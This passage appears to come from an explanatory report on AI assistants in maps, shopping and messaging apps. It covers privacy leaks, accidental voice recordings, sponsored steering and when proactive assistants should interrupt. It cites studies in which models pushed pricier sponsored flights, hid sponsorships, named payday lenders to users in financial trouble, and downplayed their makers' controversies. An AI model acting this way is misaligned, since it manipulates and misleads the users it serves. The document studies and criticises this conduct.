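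The agents protected obviously sensitive data best. They leaked 17.1% of credit card details on average, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Maps and shopping assistants use bookings and preferences most. However, the test measured what agents sent to other people, so it provides little evidence about a map that shows users their own bookings.

Both studies deliberately use difficult tasks. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked private details, and Goel and Gurevych searched for situations in which agents were likely to overshare. Goel and Gurevych advise readers to use their results to rank agents, not to estimate how often leaks happen in everyday use. The privacy norms are also partly artificial. In *AgentCIScope*, a language model playing people with three different attitudes to privacy labeled which details were private,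 and a further check compared its labels with privacy laws.

#### Groups, long conversations and hints

Group chats make the task harder because information has to be suitable for everyone present. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) used simulated workplace conversations to compare replies to a single colleague with replies to a whole group. GPT-5.5 leaked information in 14.2% of private replies and 26.7% of group replies. Five smaller models, of the kind people might run on their own devices to protect their data, did so in 57% to 70% of group replies. On-device processing can therefore keep Maya's data from the company while making it more likely that Tom's friends learn her news.

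*It Takes Two* (2026) describes a training method that cut the share of private details a small model leaked over 48 tasks from about 26% to under 5%.

Sharma and colleagues had pairs of AI agents talk to each other and found that leaks rose as much as threefold when conversations went from one turn to six. Each model's average leak rate was still below 5%. That is far lower than in the other tests, partly because the researchers counted the share of private details that a model revealed, not the share of tasks with at least one leak.

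A model can also reveal something without stating it. Elena inferred Maya's illness from the headscarves, even though the word "chemotherapy" never appeared. *InferPriv* (2026) tests replies that an assistant sends to hotels and other outsiders, and counts a leak whenever the recipient could infer the sensitive fact. This is the right standard for Maya, since Elena can't forget what she has worked out.

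#### What reduces leaks

Giving the model less information reduces leaks. *HEAMS* (2026) compares several kinds of memory on 729 tasks. An assistant with no memory leaked 1.2% of the details it should have withheld. An assistant shown everything it knew about the user leaked 50.8%, and one with a memory system that recalled only what the task needed leaked 16.7%.

The assistant with no memory was often useless, so a better measure is how often each assistant helped without leaking anything. The assistant with selective recall did so in 46% of tasks, compared with 33% for the one with no memory and 29% for the one with full memory.

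Better instructions also reduce leaks. Goel and Gurevych instructed three models to name the recipient and what would be appropriate to tell them before writing anything. Leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2% of attempted tasks, and the models also completed more tasks. A host company could add such an instruction to its assistant today.

### When voice assistants listen by mistake

Voice assistants can also pick up conversations that nobody meant them to hear. In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Daniel Dubois and colleagues played 134 hours of television to smart speakers from several companies. The speakers activated by mistake about once an hour, and on some devices a tenth of these activations lasted at least ten seconds. The researchers found no evidence of constant recording. Lea Schönherr and colleagues found more than 1,000 phrases that could activate an assistant by accident, including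 "unacceptable", which activated Alexa.

Television dialogue differs from talk at home, and these devices are older than current assistants, so today's rate could be higher or lower. Newer assistants can also act on what they hear, which creates a different problem. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies and describes assistants that mistook a nearby speaker for their user. The speaker's words could then change a request or give the speaker access to the user's information.

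In 2019 the Guardian reported that contractors who reviewed Siri recordings had heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex, often in recordings triggered by accident. Apple later agreed to pay $95 million, up to $20 per device, to settle a US lawsuit over such recordings. In January 2026 Google agreed to pay $68 million over similar claims about Google Assistant, including that it had used accidental recordings for advertising. Both companies denied wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the claims because both cases were settled.

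Apple's settlement covered people who had owned or bought a device with Siri, so a dinner guest recorded by the host's iPhone could not claim for that recording. Deleting accidental recordings immediately, before anyone reviews them, would protect the guest as well as the owner.

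## Whose interests a shopping or maps assistant serves

An assistant can handle people's information properly and still give advice that suits the host company better than the user. Loyalty means recommending what best serves the user's aims, without letting anyone else's gain affect the choice, and honesty means not creating false beliefs.

Suppose someone types "vacuum cleaner for a small flat" into a shop's search bar. Two models would do the job equally well, the shop's own brand at £140 and another maker's at £110. If the assistant puts the own-brand model first and describes both accurately, it favours the shop without saying anything false. If it invents a fault in the own-brand model to save the shopper £30, it is acting in the shopper's interest but lying to them.

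It is harder for an assistant to be honest when it puts the shop's interests ahead of the shopper's. Suppose it lists the shop's own-brand vacuum cleaner first because of the profit margin. If the shopper asks why that model came first, it would be false to say the reason was suction.

A loyal assistant can also overlook the cheaper model by mistake. The shopper loses the same £30 and usually can't tell whether the cause was a mistake or disloyalty.

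### Shop assistant, broker or fiduciary

A human shop assistant works for the shop. Customers expect some promotion and protect themselves by looking elsewhere. The shop assistant shouldn't lie about a vacuum cleaner, but doesn't have to mention that the shop across the road sells it for less.

A broker, such as a mortgage broker, looks for a deal on the client's behalf but often earns a commission from the company that wins the business. The client then gets help without paying the broker, but the broker has a reason to prefer whichever company pays the most. Rules therefore tend to require brokers to disclose the commission and recommend a suitable deal.

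A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has a legal duty to put the client's interests first and can't profit from a conflict of interest without the client's informed consent. A fiduciary would recommend the £110 vacuum cleaner, or tell the shopper to change the filter in the old one. Advice to buy nothing is a useful test of whose interests an assistant serves, because a shop has little reason to give it.

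People who use a shop's AI assistant can reasonably assume it works for the shop. But a large online marketplace carries goods from many competing sellers, so its assistant can look like an independent guide to the market. Amazon's assistant can also remember the ages of a customer's children, which makes it seem more like a personal adviser than a salesperson.

Users probably expect more of a maps assistant than of a shopping assistant. Someone who asks for the fastest route would feel cheated by a detour past a petrol station that had paid for it. The fiduciary standard seems right for routes, especially since a driver can't check the alternatives. A question about where to eat is closer to what people would ask a broker, and many users know that restaurants advertise on maps.

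Wu, Liu and colleagues argue in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026) that people commonly assume a chatbot's answers are roughly objective. If people make the same assumption in a shopping app, they will expect its assistant to serve their interests more than it does.

### How a recommendation becomes biased

The most familiar cause is paid placement, where a seller pays to appear first. Shoppers can learn about this from a "sponsored" label, but an assistant also interprets the request and discards most products before it shows any. *The Agentic Commerce Frontier*, an industry newsletter, points out that shoppers can't tell from a label on one product whether sellers' money changed the shortlist.

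A host company may also favour its own goods. The EU's Digital Markets Act already bans the largest platforms from doing this in their rankings. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, the law professor Busch (2026) expects similar problems with assistants built into marketplaces. He thinks these will be harder to detect because consumers can't see how an assistant reached its decision.

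Such a preference could come from training, even if no one at the host company asked for it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested how 21 models discussed 206 negative news stories about the seven companies that made them. Some companies' models played down their own maker's controversies. The study covered news rather than products, and it did not establish why only some companies' models did this. But Google, Meta and Amazon run their own models inside their own apps, so the same tendency could affect what an assistant tells a customer about a fault in a speaker the company makes.

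The host company can get the same result more easily by adding one sentence to the assistant's hidden instructions that favours a supplier, and it can change that sentence every day.

An assistant that can look up only one shop's stock can't recommend anything else, even if nobody intends any bias and its instructions put the customer first. It can at least say "of the vacuum cleaners sold here", which does the shop little harm and lets the customer know there may be better ones elsewhere.

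Finally, models have biases of their own, such as a preference for items in a certain position on the page. These biases weren't designed to benefit anyone, but sellers who discover them can exploit them.

### What models do when told to favour a sponsor

Wu and colleagues tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. Hidden instructions encouraged the model, but did not require it, to favour airlines that paid the site a commission. When a user asked for a flight, the model could choose between a sponsored one and a similar one at roughly half the price. The researchers picked the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial so that a model's bias for or against a particular airline would not affect the result.

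Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. This means that people can pay more because of what a model guesses about their income, although the difference may look considerate because the extra cost hurts a rich person less.

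In a second experiment, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor and asked the model to book it. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to disclose it in 98% of such cases, although it almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted. The disclosure figures count any failure to mention the sponsorship, so they don't show that the models were trying to hide it.

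To find out what the models were weighing, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted this formula to the recommendations:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + γ*rc*ₛ

Here *c*ₛ and *c*ₙ are the prices of the sponsored and the other flight, *w* is the user's wealth and *r* is the commission rate. A large β means the model recommends the sponsored flight less often when the extra cost is large for that user. A large γ means the model recommends it more often when the company earns more from it. α is the model's tendency to recommend the sponsored flight regardless of the extra cost to the user or the company's earnings.

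Most models changed their recommendations in response to the user's wealth, but few did so consistently in response to the commission. This suggests they mostly followed the request to favour sponsors regardless of how much the company stood to gain. Some models, though, already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly have made them recommend it more.

A host company can't rely on instructions alone to make an assistant serve the customer. When instructed to act only in the customer's interest, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time. Newer models have replaced all of these and may behave differently, so a company would have to test the model it uses.

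*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials. In another test, the models had instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, and the user described being in financial trouble. The OpenAI models named a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. An assistant that puts the user's interests second does far more harm when it recommends a payday loan than when it recommends a flight.

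Maier and colleagues also found that users could defend against sponsored flights simply by asking for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation. This cut the open models' rate from 46.9% to 1.0% and the OpenAI models' rate from 53% to zero. However, someone who types three words into a shop's search bar is unlikely to ask for a table, and the table would contain only products the shop sells. The host company could have its assistant compare products this way every time.

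### Whether people notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports an experiment on how sponsored recommendations affect shoppers. Each of the 2,012 participants chose an e-book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some used ordinary search, and others talked to one of five models.

| What participants used | Share who chose a sponsored book |
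|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chat, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chat, model told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Putting sponsored books first in the chat made little difference to how often people chose them, compared with search. People chose them much more often when the model argued for them. The labels and the warning together lowered that rate by less than six percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Only 22% of people who talked to a persuasive model without labels noticed any bias, and 15% did when the model tried to hide it.

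The study doesn't show that people ended up with worse books. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average. Participants were also about as willing to give up their book for a dollar whichever system they had used. In a real shop, sellers might pay most to promote products that are expensive or hard to sell, so steering could harm customers more.

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with 179 people that compared a chatbot without ads to versions with labelled and unlabelled ads. Participants struggled to detect the ads and gave higher ratings to answers with unlabelled ads. Once they learnt about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive. High satisfaction scores are therefore poor evidence that an assistant serves its users' interests.

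### Biases that nobody paid for

Models can choose badly even without a sponsor. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and had three models each buy one. They shuffled the positions and randomly varied the prices, ratings and tags to measure the effect of each separately.

All three models chose products in the top row more often, but they differed on the columns. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle two. If Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it was about five times as likely to choose it in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position hardly reduced these effects.

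Tags also changed a model's chance of choosing a product, as the next table shows for a product it would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

| Model | With "Sponsored" tag | With "Overall Pick" tag |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

The models gave slightly less weight to advertising but a great deal of weight to the shop's own endorsement. A shop could therefore steer a customer's independent agent by putting its endorsement badge on the products it most wants to sell.

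Sellers can also influence the models. When another AI rewrote a product's description without inventing features, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built mostly by Microsoft researchers, in which AI agents buy from other AI agents. Each customer's agent had to find the lowest price for a request, such as a certain dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The researchers scored an order as the value of a fulfilled request minus the price, so an order that missed even one requirement counted as a loss equal to its price.

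The agents usually took the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. A first offer was 10 to 30 times as likely to succeed as a later one. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying quickly than from cooking better or charging less. Customers' total benefit also fell when the list of search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

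These agents had no conflict of interest. Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses to mistakes, so a duty of loyalty alone would not have prevented them. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and their particular biases may have changed or disappeared. Allouah and colleagues found that one update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. A host company would turn such a mistake into disloyalty if it discovered that its assistant favours the first product on the page and then put its own brand there.

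### What Google and Amazon say about paid results

Google Search groups text ads under a "Sponsored results" heading, so users can tell which links are ads. The heading stays visible as people scroll and can also appear above or below an AI Overview. Users can collapse the group of ads.

Google has been less definite about Ask Maps. It announced no ads at the launch in March 2026, and executives declined to say whether businesses could eventually pay for placement, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Maps Launches AI Conversational Search With Ask Maps*. GSQi's *Ask Maps in Google Maps* reports that the Gemini team said it wasn't ruling ads out. By August, Google had still not described any advertising inside the assistant, PPC Land reported.

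There is already plenty of advertising around Ask Maps. PPC Land cites an analysis of 1,200 mobile reports in which the share of local business results carrying ads rose from under 3% in November 2025 to 22% in January 2026. Since May, advertisers have been able to buy campaigns that run only on Google Maps. Apple planned to introduce ads in its maps app in the US and Canada in summer 2026, including among its suggested places, according to Location Business News' *Google Maps Rolls Out AI-Powered ‘Ask Maps’ and Major Immersive Navigation Overhaul*. In December, Adegbola (2026) reported in *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* that Google planned to use people's conversations with its chatbot to identify when they might want to buy something. Ask Maps also runs on Gemini, so it probably won't stay free of ads for long.

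Amazon already sells sponsored prompts that invite shoppers to ask its assistant about a product. Shoppers can learn from a label that a seller paid for the prompt, but not whether payment affects the assistant's answers, which matters more.

### Should assistants have a duty of loyalty?

The case for a legal duty of loyalty rests on how much users depend on the assistant. They hand over part of the decision, often because they lack the time or knowledge to make it themselves, and they can't inspect how the assistant decided. The assistant may also know their budget, their family and their worries. The law imposes duties of loyalty on lawyers and trustees for similar reasons. Labels are a weak substitute for such a duty if more than half of people choose a sponsored book despite being warned.

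The main objection to a duty of loyalty is that advertising pays for services people use for free, and users know this. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users but just over 50 million subscribers, according to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), so about one in eighteen pays. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in the US, after internal documents projected a $14 billion loss by the end of the year (NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026)). If a duty of loyalty ended advertising, people who can't afford a subscription could lose the most. Sellers' money can also fund discounts for users.

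This is a good argument for allowing ads near an assistant's answers, but a poor one for letting them change the answers. OpenAI promised to label its ads and keep them separate from ChatGPT's responses, which suggests a company can sell advertising without selling its recommendations. The argument also fits maps better than shops, since a shop already earns money when the customer buys something. Most people know that Google and Amazon sell ads, but the book experiment suggests they don't recognise when an assistant is steering them.

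A full fiduciary duty would still be too much for a shop. It could require Amazon's assistant to send customers to a cheaper competitor, and few shops would offer an assistant on those terms. A narrower duty would let the shop decide which products its assistant covers, as long as it tells users, but would require the assistant to choose among those products according to what the user asked for. The assistant could still show the shop's £140 vacuum cleaner, but it could not recommend that model over an equally good £110 one to earn the shop a higher margin.

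#### Proposals in the UK and the EU

In its research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority sees benefits in agents that find better deals, particularly for people who lack the time or confidence to shop around. But it warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and could steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less. The more an agent adapts to each person, the harder this steering is to see.

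The regulator thinks existing law already covers much of this. In its view, a company probably breaks the law if it uses an agent that pushes or tricks people into choices that leave them worse off financially, and its guidance for businesses makes the company responsible for what its agent does. This protection is weaker than a duty of loyalty, because someone has to show harm. In the book experiment, the persuasive models changed what people chose, but it would be hard to prove that anyone lost money.

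Busch goes further and suggests that the EU may need "loyalty by design" obligations for companies that provide agents, and a duty to disclose commercial relationships that could influence a recommendation. The European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, has already drafted a model rule that would require providers to disclose conflicts of interest. Busch also thinks current EU rules on explaining rankings probably extend to agents' recommendations, and he wanted the Digital Fairness Act to deal with agents directly.

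Busch would not treat all assistants alike. An assistant built into a marketplace may favour the marketplace's goods, but he sees a greater danger in one built into a phone's operating system, because it could become the only route through which the phone's owner shops. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and all three could have to follow the rules he proposes. However, Busch writes in a personal capacity, and his proposals would not make business easier for these companies.

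Of his two proposals, the design obligation looks more promising, because disclosure labels had little effect in the book experiment. An authority with access to an assistant could also enforce the obligation by sending the same thousand requests with and without a sponsor in the assistant's instructions, much as Wu and colleagues varied the commissions, and checking whether the recommendations change.

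## When an assistant should speak up and when it should stay silent

Even a loyal assistant can give good advice at a bad moment. A driver may want to know where to park near a theatre, but not while joining a motorway. An assistant that can take the initiative, by speaking, suggesting or acting without being asked at that moment, may interrupt someone who doesn't want help or stay silent when they would have welcomed it.

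*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) weighs these mistakes against each other, and researchers still build on its approach. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can start something. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that they would want to arrange a meeting. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

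### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability that the user wants help, given everything the software can observe. The benefit is how much better off a wanted intervention leaves the user, compared with silence. The cost is how much worse off an unwanted one leaves them. On average, intervening does more good than harm when

*p* × benefit > (1 − *p*) × cost

which rearranges to

*p* > cost / (cost + benefit)

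Horvitz gives a value to each of four outcomes (acting or not acting, when the user does or doesn't want it) and finds the probability at which acting and not acting are equally good. The shorter formula follows from his equations because only the differences in value between acting and not acting affect the result. The earlier choice between opt-in and opt-out used the same calculation, but for a whole population of users instead of one moment.

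Suppose a driver is ten minutes from the theatre, and a map assistant could read out three nearby car parks with their prices. If the driver wants the list, reading it out gains 4 points. If not, it interrupts a conversation and loses 6 points. The assistant should speak only if it is more than 60% sure that the driver wants the list, because the threshold is 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.6. A distraction is more dangerous in heavy traffic, and if the loss rises to 16 points, the threshold becomes 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8. Only the ratio of the gain to the loss matters, so 40 and 60 would give the same threshold as 4 and 6.

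The benefit can also change. Horvitz notes that failing to help someone does more harm when they are in a hurry, which lowers the threshold. If the driver is late for the play and the list is now worth 16 points, the threshold falls to 0.5 even in heavy traffic.

A good threshold doesn't help if the assistant's probability estimate is wrong. Suppose the assistant is 85% sure that a driver in heavy traffic wants the list, but only 60% of drivers in that situation do. It will speak, and the average result will be 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 16, a loss of 4 points.

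#### Asking first

The assistant could also ask "Parking options?" and wait. Suppose that in heavy traffic, silence scores zero and asking gains 3 points if the driver wants the list, a little less than reading it out because the driver has to answer first. If the driver doesn't want the list, asking loses only 1 point.

Asking is then better than silence when 3*p* − (1 − *p*) > 0, so when *p* is above 0.25. Reading out the list is better than asking when 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 3*p* − (1 − *p*), so when *p* is above about 0.94.

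| Probability that the driver wants the list | Silence | Asking | Reading it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | **0** | −0.2 | −12.0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | **1.0** | −6.0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | **2.4** | 1.0 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 2.9 | **3.4** |

At a probability of 0.85, the two-way rule would have had the assistant read out the list, but asking is more than twice as good. Asking is the best choice over a wide range of probabilities here because the question subtracts so few points. If it subtracted 12 points, asking would not be the best choice at any probability. A pop-up that covers the map until the driver closes it could easily subtract that many.

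To limit disruption, LookOut apologised and disappeared if the user didn't answer its question. It also waited before offering help, because Horvitz had found that people wanted more time to read longer emails. When it couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the relevant week instead of guessing. The paper explains these methods but doesn't test whether they left users better off.

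### What happened with Clippy

The best-known assistant to get this wrong is Microsoft's Office Assistant, usually remembered as Clippy, the animated paperclip. The research behind it began in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an early experiment in which people with varying skill worked on tasks in Excel. They believed an experimental help system was monitoring them, but human experts in another room could see their screens and typed the advice.

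The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and their bad guesses caused serious problems. People took the advice seriously even though they knew the system was experimental. After a bad guess, they tried features unrelated to their task. This convinced the experts that the guess had been right, so they gave more of the same advice. With practice, the experts became more cautious and began their tips with phrases such as "if you are trying to do x".

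The researchers then built a prototype for Excel that covered about 40 kinds of problem. It detected signs of difficulty, such as searching through several menus and then pausing, and updated its estimates of what help the user might need and how likely they were to welcome it at that moment. When the second estimate passed a threshold, a small window appeared. If the user ignored the window, it closed with a brief apology, and the same advice did not return until the likely problem changed. A slider in the window, which the researchers called a "volume control", let the user raise or lower the threshold.

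Office 97 included very little of this. The Office Assistant used probabilities to interpret requests for help across thousands of possible goals. But it kept no long-term record of the user's skill, considered only a few recent actions, and did not use the estimate of whether someone would welcome an interruption. According to Horvitz in *Lumiere Project*, a fairly simple set of rules decided when the character offered a tip. The researchers had worried beforehand that this would distract people.

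Under such rules, Microsoft's Office Assistant would offer help with a letter to anyone who typed "Dear", whether it was their first letter or they had already dismissed the offer fifty times. Microsoft turned the assistant off by default in 2001 and left it out of Office 2007.

The researchers' account favors their own version, which never had to satisfy millions of customers. An assistant with good probability estimates might still have annoyed people by having a face. But their experiment had identified the problem years earlier, and Horvitz says Microsoft did over 25,000 hours of usability research on Office 97. The company still released the assistant without the parts of the design that limited its interruptions.

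### What studies of proactive assistants found

*Proactive behavior in voice assistants* (Bérubé, Nißen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 studies of voice assistants that start conversations. Sixteen of the studies concerned homes or cars. The review found clear benefits only in emergencies and when safety was at stake. Results for everything else were mixed.

Under the threshold rule, if warning someone about a real fire is worth 1,000 points and a false alarm loses 6, the assistant should speak whenever the probability of a fire is above about 0.6%. Few suggestions about parking or shopping are valuable enough to justify speaking at such low odds. However, an assistant that followed this rule strictly could be wrong more than 99 times out of 100, and people would soon stop listening. The rule doesn't account for this because it treats each interruption as a separate decision.

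The evidence is also limited. Only seven of the 21 studies compared a proactive assistant with one that waited for a request. Eight tested a proactive assistant without any comparison, so they can show which interruptions people prefer but not whether people would rather have none. In several studies, people judged descriptions of scenarios without using the assistant.

*May I Interrupt?* surveyed people about eight situations in which a smart speaker starts talking. Their ratings were surprisingly positive, but they worried about privacy, losing control, and being interrupted while spending time with others. Interruptions are easier to like in a survey because respondents don't have to stop what they are doing.

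#### Finding a good moment

For *Is Now a Good Time?* (2019), Semmens and colleagues repeatedly asked 63 drivers that question during a 50-minute drive and analysed 2,734 answers. Data from the car helped predict when drivers were willing to listen, but it missed things that depended on the driver and the surroundings. A map app on a phone usually has even less data than the car does, and although it can detect that the driver has slowed down, it can't detect that a child in the back has started crying.

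Cha and colleagues (2020) found that people in student rooms were more open to a smart speaker's questions when they had just come in or were moving between activities, and less open when they were busy, concentrating or in a bad mood. Other researchers have compared ways for a speaker to start a conversation, and most participants preferred it to ask first whether they were available.

#### Asking in a smart home

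A smart-home experiment with six pairs of participants looked at what happens when the assistant understands people well. In each pair, one person spent about two and a half hours in a studio flat, cooking, exercising or watching television, and believed that an AI was running the flat. The other person played the AI, watching through four cameras, controlling the lights, blinds, television and music, and speaking through a smart speaker.

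The hidden partners started an exchange about 30 times per session, and no resident reported annoyance. They always asked before adjusting the devices, though they could have done it silently. The residents wanted to be asked even when the answer seemed obvious. When one resident put on a film while music was playing, the assistant offered to turn the music off. She liked the offer but said she might occasionally want both and would hate having to turn the music back on.

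Residents often turned down suggestions that they liked and wanted to hear again another day. This complicates learning from refusals, the obvious remedy for Clippy, because software that treats every "no" as evidence against a suggestion may drop a useful one that came at the wrong moment. It could instead lower its estimate of how welcome the suggestion is in that situation, and stop offering it only after repeated refusals or when the user says so.

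The experiment involved a few people in their twenties in a single session. Hidden design students acted as the assistant, so it had a human's understanding of the room. The researchers had asked the students to respect the residents' control, which partly explains why they always asked. The experiment shows that 30 well-judged interruptions can be welcome, but an ordinary speaker might not judge when to interrupt as well as the students did.

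#### Making interruptions cheaper

*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of longer use in writing, which is relevant to messaging apps. For a week, 16 people used a text editor with AI helpers that they had set up themselves. Each person chose what a helper should do and when it should consider making a suggestion, for example after a pause if a claim lacked evidence. Suggestions appeared in a panel beside the text.

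The writers often ignored the suggestions to keep their flow. They found them less intrusive when the display was light and the wording didn't tell them what to do. A wrong suggestion at the edge of the screen barely disturbs the user, so an assistant can show one there when it isn't sure enough to read it aloud. A company can therefore make its assistant less annoying by changing how it presents suggestions, even if they are no more accurate.

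Zhang and colleagues point out that a pause may mean the writer is stuck, concentrating or rereading. Someone who stops halfway through a message to their sister may be deciding whether to apologise, and an assistant that offers to finish the sentence could interrupt them.

### Two recent formulations

#### PASK and the price of interruption

Horvitz's rule covers one decision, whereas an ambient assistant makes one every few seconds. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PASK*, describe a system that follows a conversation or a lecture and offers help without a request. They define its goal as making the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

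Σ γᵗ (*R*ₜ − λ*C*ₜ)

*R*ₜ is the value of the help given at moment *t*, and *C*ₜ is the harm from an unnecessary, badly timed or unsuitable intervention. λ sets how heavily interruptions count against help, and γ gives later moments less weight. Because the sum runs over time, it can in principle include the harm done when false alarms lead people to stop listening to the assistant.

For a single moment, the formula reduces to Horvitz's rule with the cost multiplied by λ. In the parking example, where the benefit is 4 and the cost is 6, setting λ to 2 raises the threshold from 0.6 to 12 / (12 + 4) = 0.75.

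A model called IntentFlow reads a running transcript. Each time new text arrives, it stays silent, gives quick help based on what someone has just said, or searches its memory of the user before deciding whether to help. Training did not use the formula directly. The model was rewarded for intervening at a suitable time, and another language model scored whether its help was reasonable, necessary and close to what the person needed. Nobody measured how much an interruption burdened the user, so λ and *C* describe an aim more than a working part of the system.

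In a test of several models on 100 real sessions, many were good at helping or at staying silent, but not at both. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly stayed silent in 93.4% of cases where nobody needed help, but gave suitable help in only 38.9% of cases where someone did. The corresponding figures were 78.3% and 83.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 85.2% and 83.1% for IntentFlow. IntentFlow had an advantage because some of its training data came from the same collection of sessions. The other models were mostly small and fast, and newer ones may do better.

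In conversations of up to 60 turns, Gemini 3 Flash interrupted more as the conversation went on. Its accuracy at staying silent fell from 96.2% in the first four turns to 72.9% in the last four. GPT-5 Mini took about eight seconds per decision on average, compared with about a second and a half for IntentFlow. In eight seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels more than 100 metres and may have passed the turning.

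Xie and colleagues also asked three groups of 20 people to rate the system. They rated it highest for learning and lowest for daily life, where many ratings were 2 or 3 and some were 1. When someone is following a lecture, their goal is fairly clear. Maps, shopping and messaging apps mostly belong to daily life, although an open map at least indicates that someone wants to go somewhere.

#### Scene, context and behaviour

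Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an AI Act?*, examine what software needs to understand before it can estimate what someone wants. They separate the scene, which anyone could observe, from the context, which is what the situation means to the person in it. A living room looks much the same whether it's yours or a friend's, but you would behave differently in each. A third group of factors affects what the person is likely to do. These include their attitudes, abilities, opportunities and motivation, and whatever finally prompts them to act.

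In one example, someone boards a bus after work and puts on music. The scene is a passenger with a phone, while the context is that the passenger has had a stressful day and wants a few minutes' relief. An assistant that considered only the scene might suggest shopping to fill the time.

The researchers derive five principles from this model. An assistant should fit its help to what the person is doing, consider what the situation means to them, choose a suitable time, adjust how strongly it intervenes, and leave the person in control. These principles help explain why a probability based on location and speed can be badly wrong. They don't specify how a designer should weigh one factor against another, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested the model. LG Electronics, which makes home appliances, funded the work and employs some of the authors.

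The model also raises a privacy problem, because the context it treats as relevant includes heart rate, hormones, personal interests and social relationships. An assistant that knew all this might interrupt people less often, but it would have to observe them far more. Asking a short question is sometimes a better way to understand a situation, because the person decides how much to reveal.

### Objections to the calculation

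#### The company sets the numbers

The threshold protects users only if it is based on their own gains and losses. A host company also gains when people use its assistant, and it usually chooses the settings. Suppose the company gains the equivalent of 2 points whenever the assistant speaks, and adds them to the score for each announcement in the parking example. A wanted announcement then scores 6 and an unwanted one scores −4, so the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4. At a probability of 0.5, the assistant will speak, the company will gain 2 points, and the driver will lose 1 on average.

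Horvitz let LookOut's users set the values or the thresholds, and the Lumière prototype had a slider. Such controls are a good solution for people who use them, but most people leave defaults alone, so the company would still decide how often most users get interrupted.

A better reply is that the calculation makes this kind of bias easier to identify. Even an assistant with no explicit numbers behaves as if it had some. If a map assistant speaks up whenever there is a 30% chance that the driver wants to hear from it, it is treating an unwanted interruption as less than half as bad as a missed chance to help. An auditor could then ask drivers whether they agree, but would need access to the company's records, which outsiders rarely have.

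#### Users differ

A default based on the average user can be wrong for nearly everyone. Suppose a wanted announcement gives any driver 4 points of benefit. Half of drivers enjoy company and lose only 2 points from an unwanted announcement, while the other half find it stressful and lose 16. The assistant should speak to the first group when the probability that the announcement is wanted is above 0.33, and to the second when it is above 0.8. The average loss is 9, which gives a single threshold of 0.69. At a probability of 0.75, an assistant using that threshold would speak to everybody and harm the stressed drivers on average. At 0.5, it would stay silent, and the sociable drivers would miss something useful.

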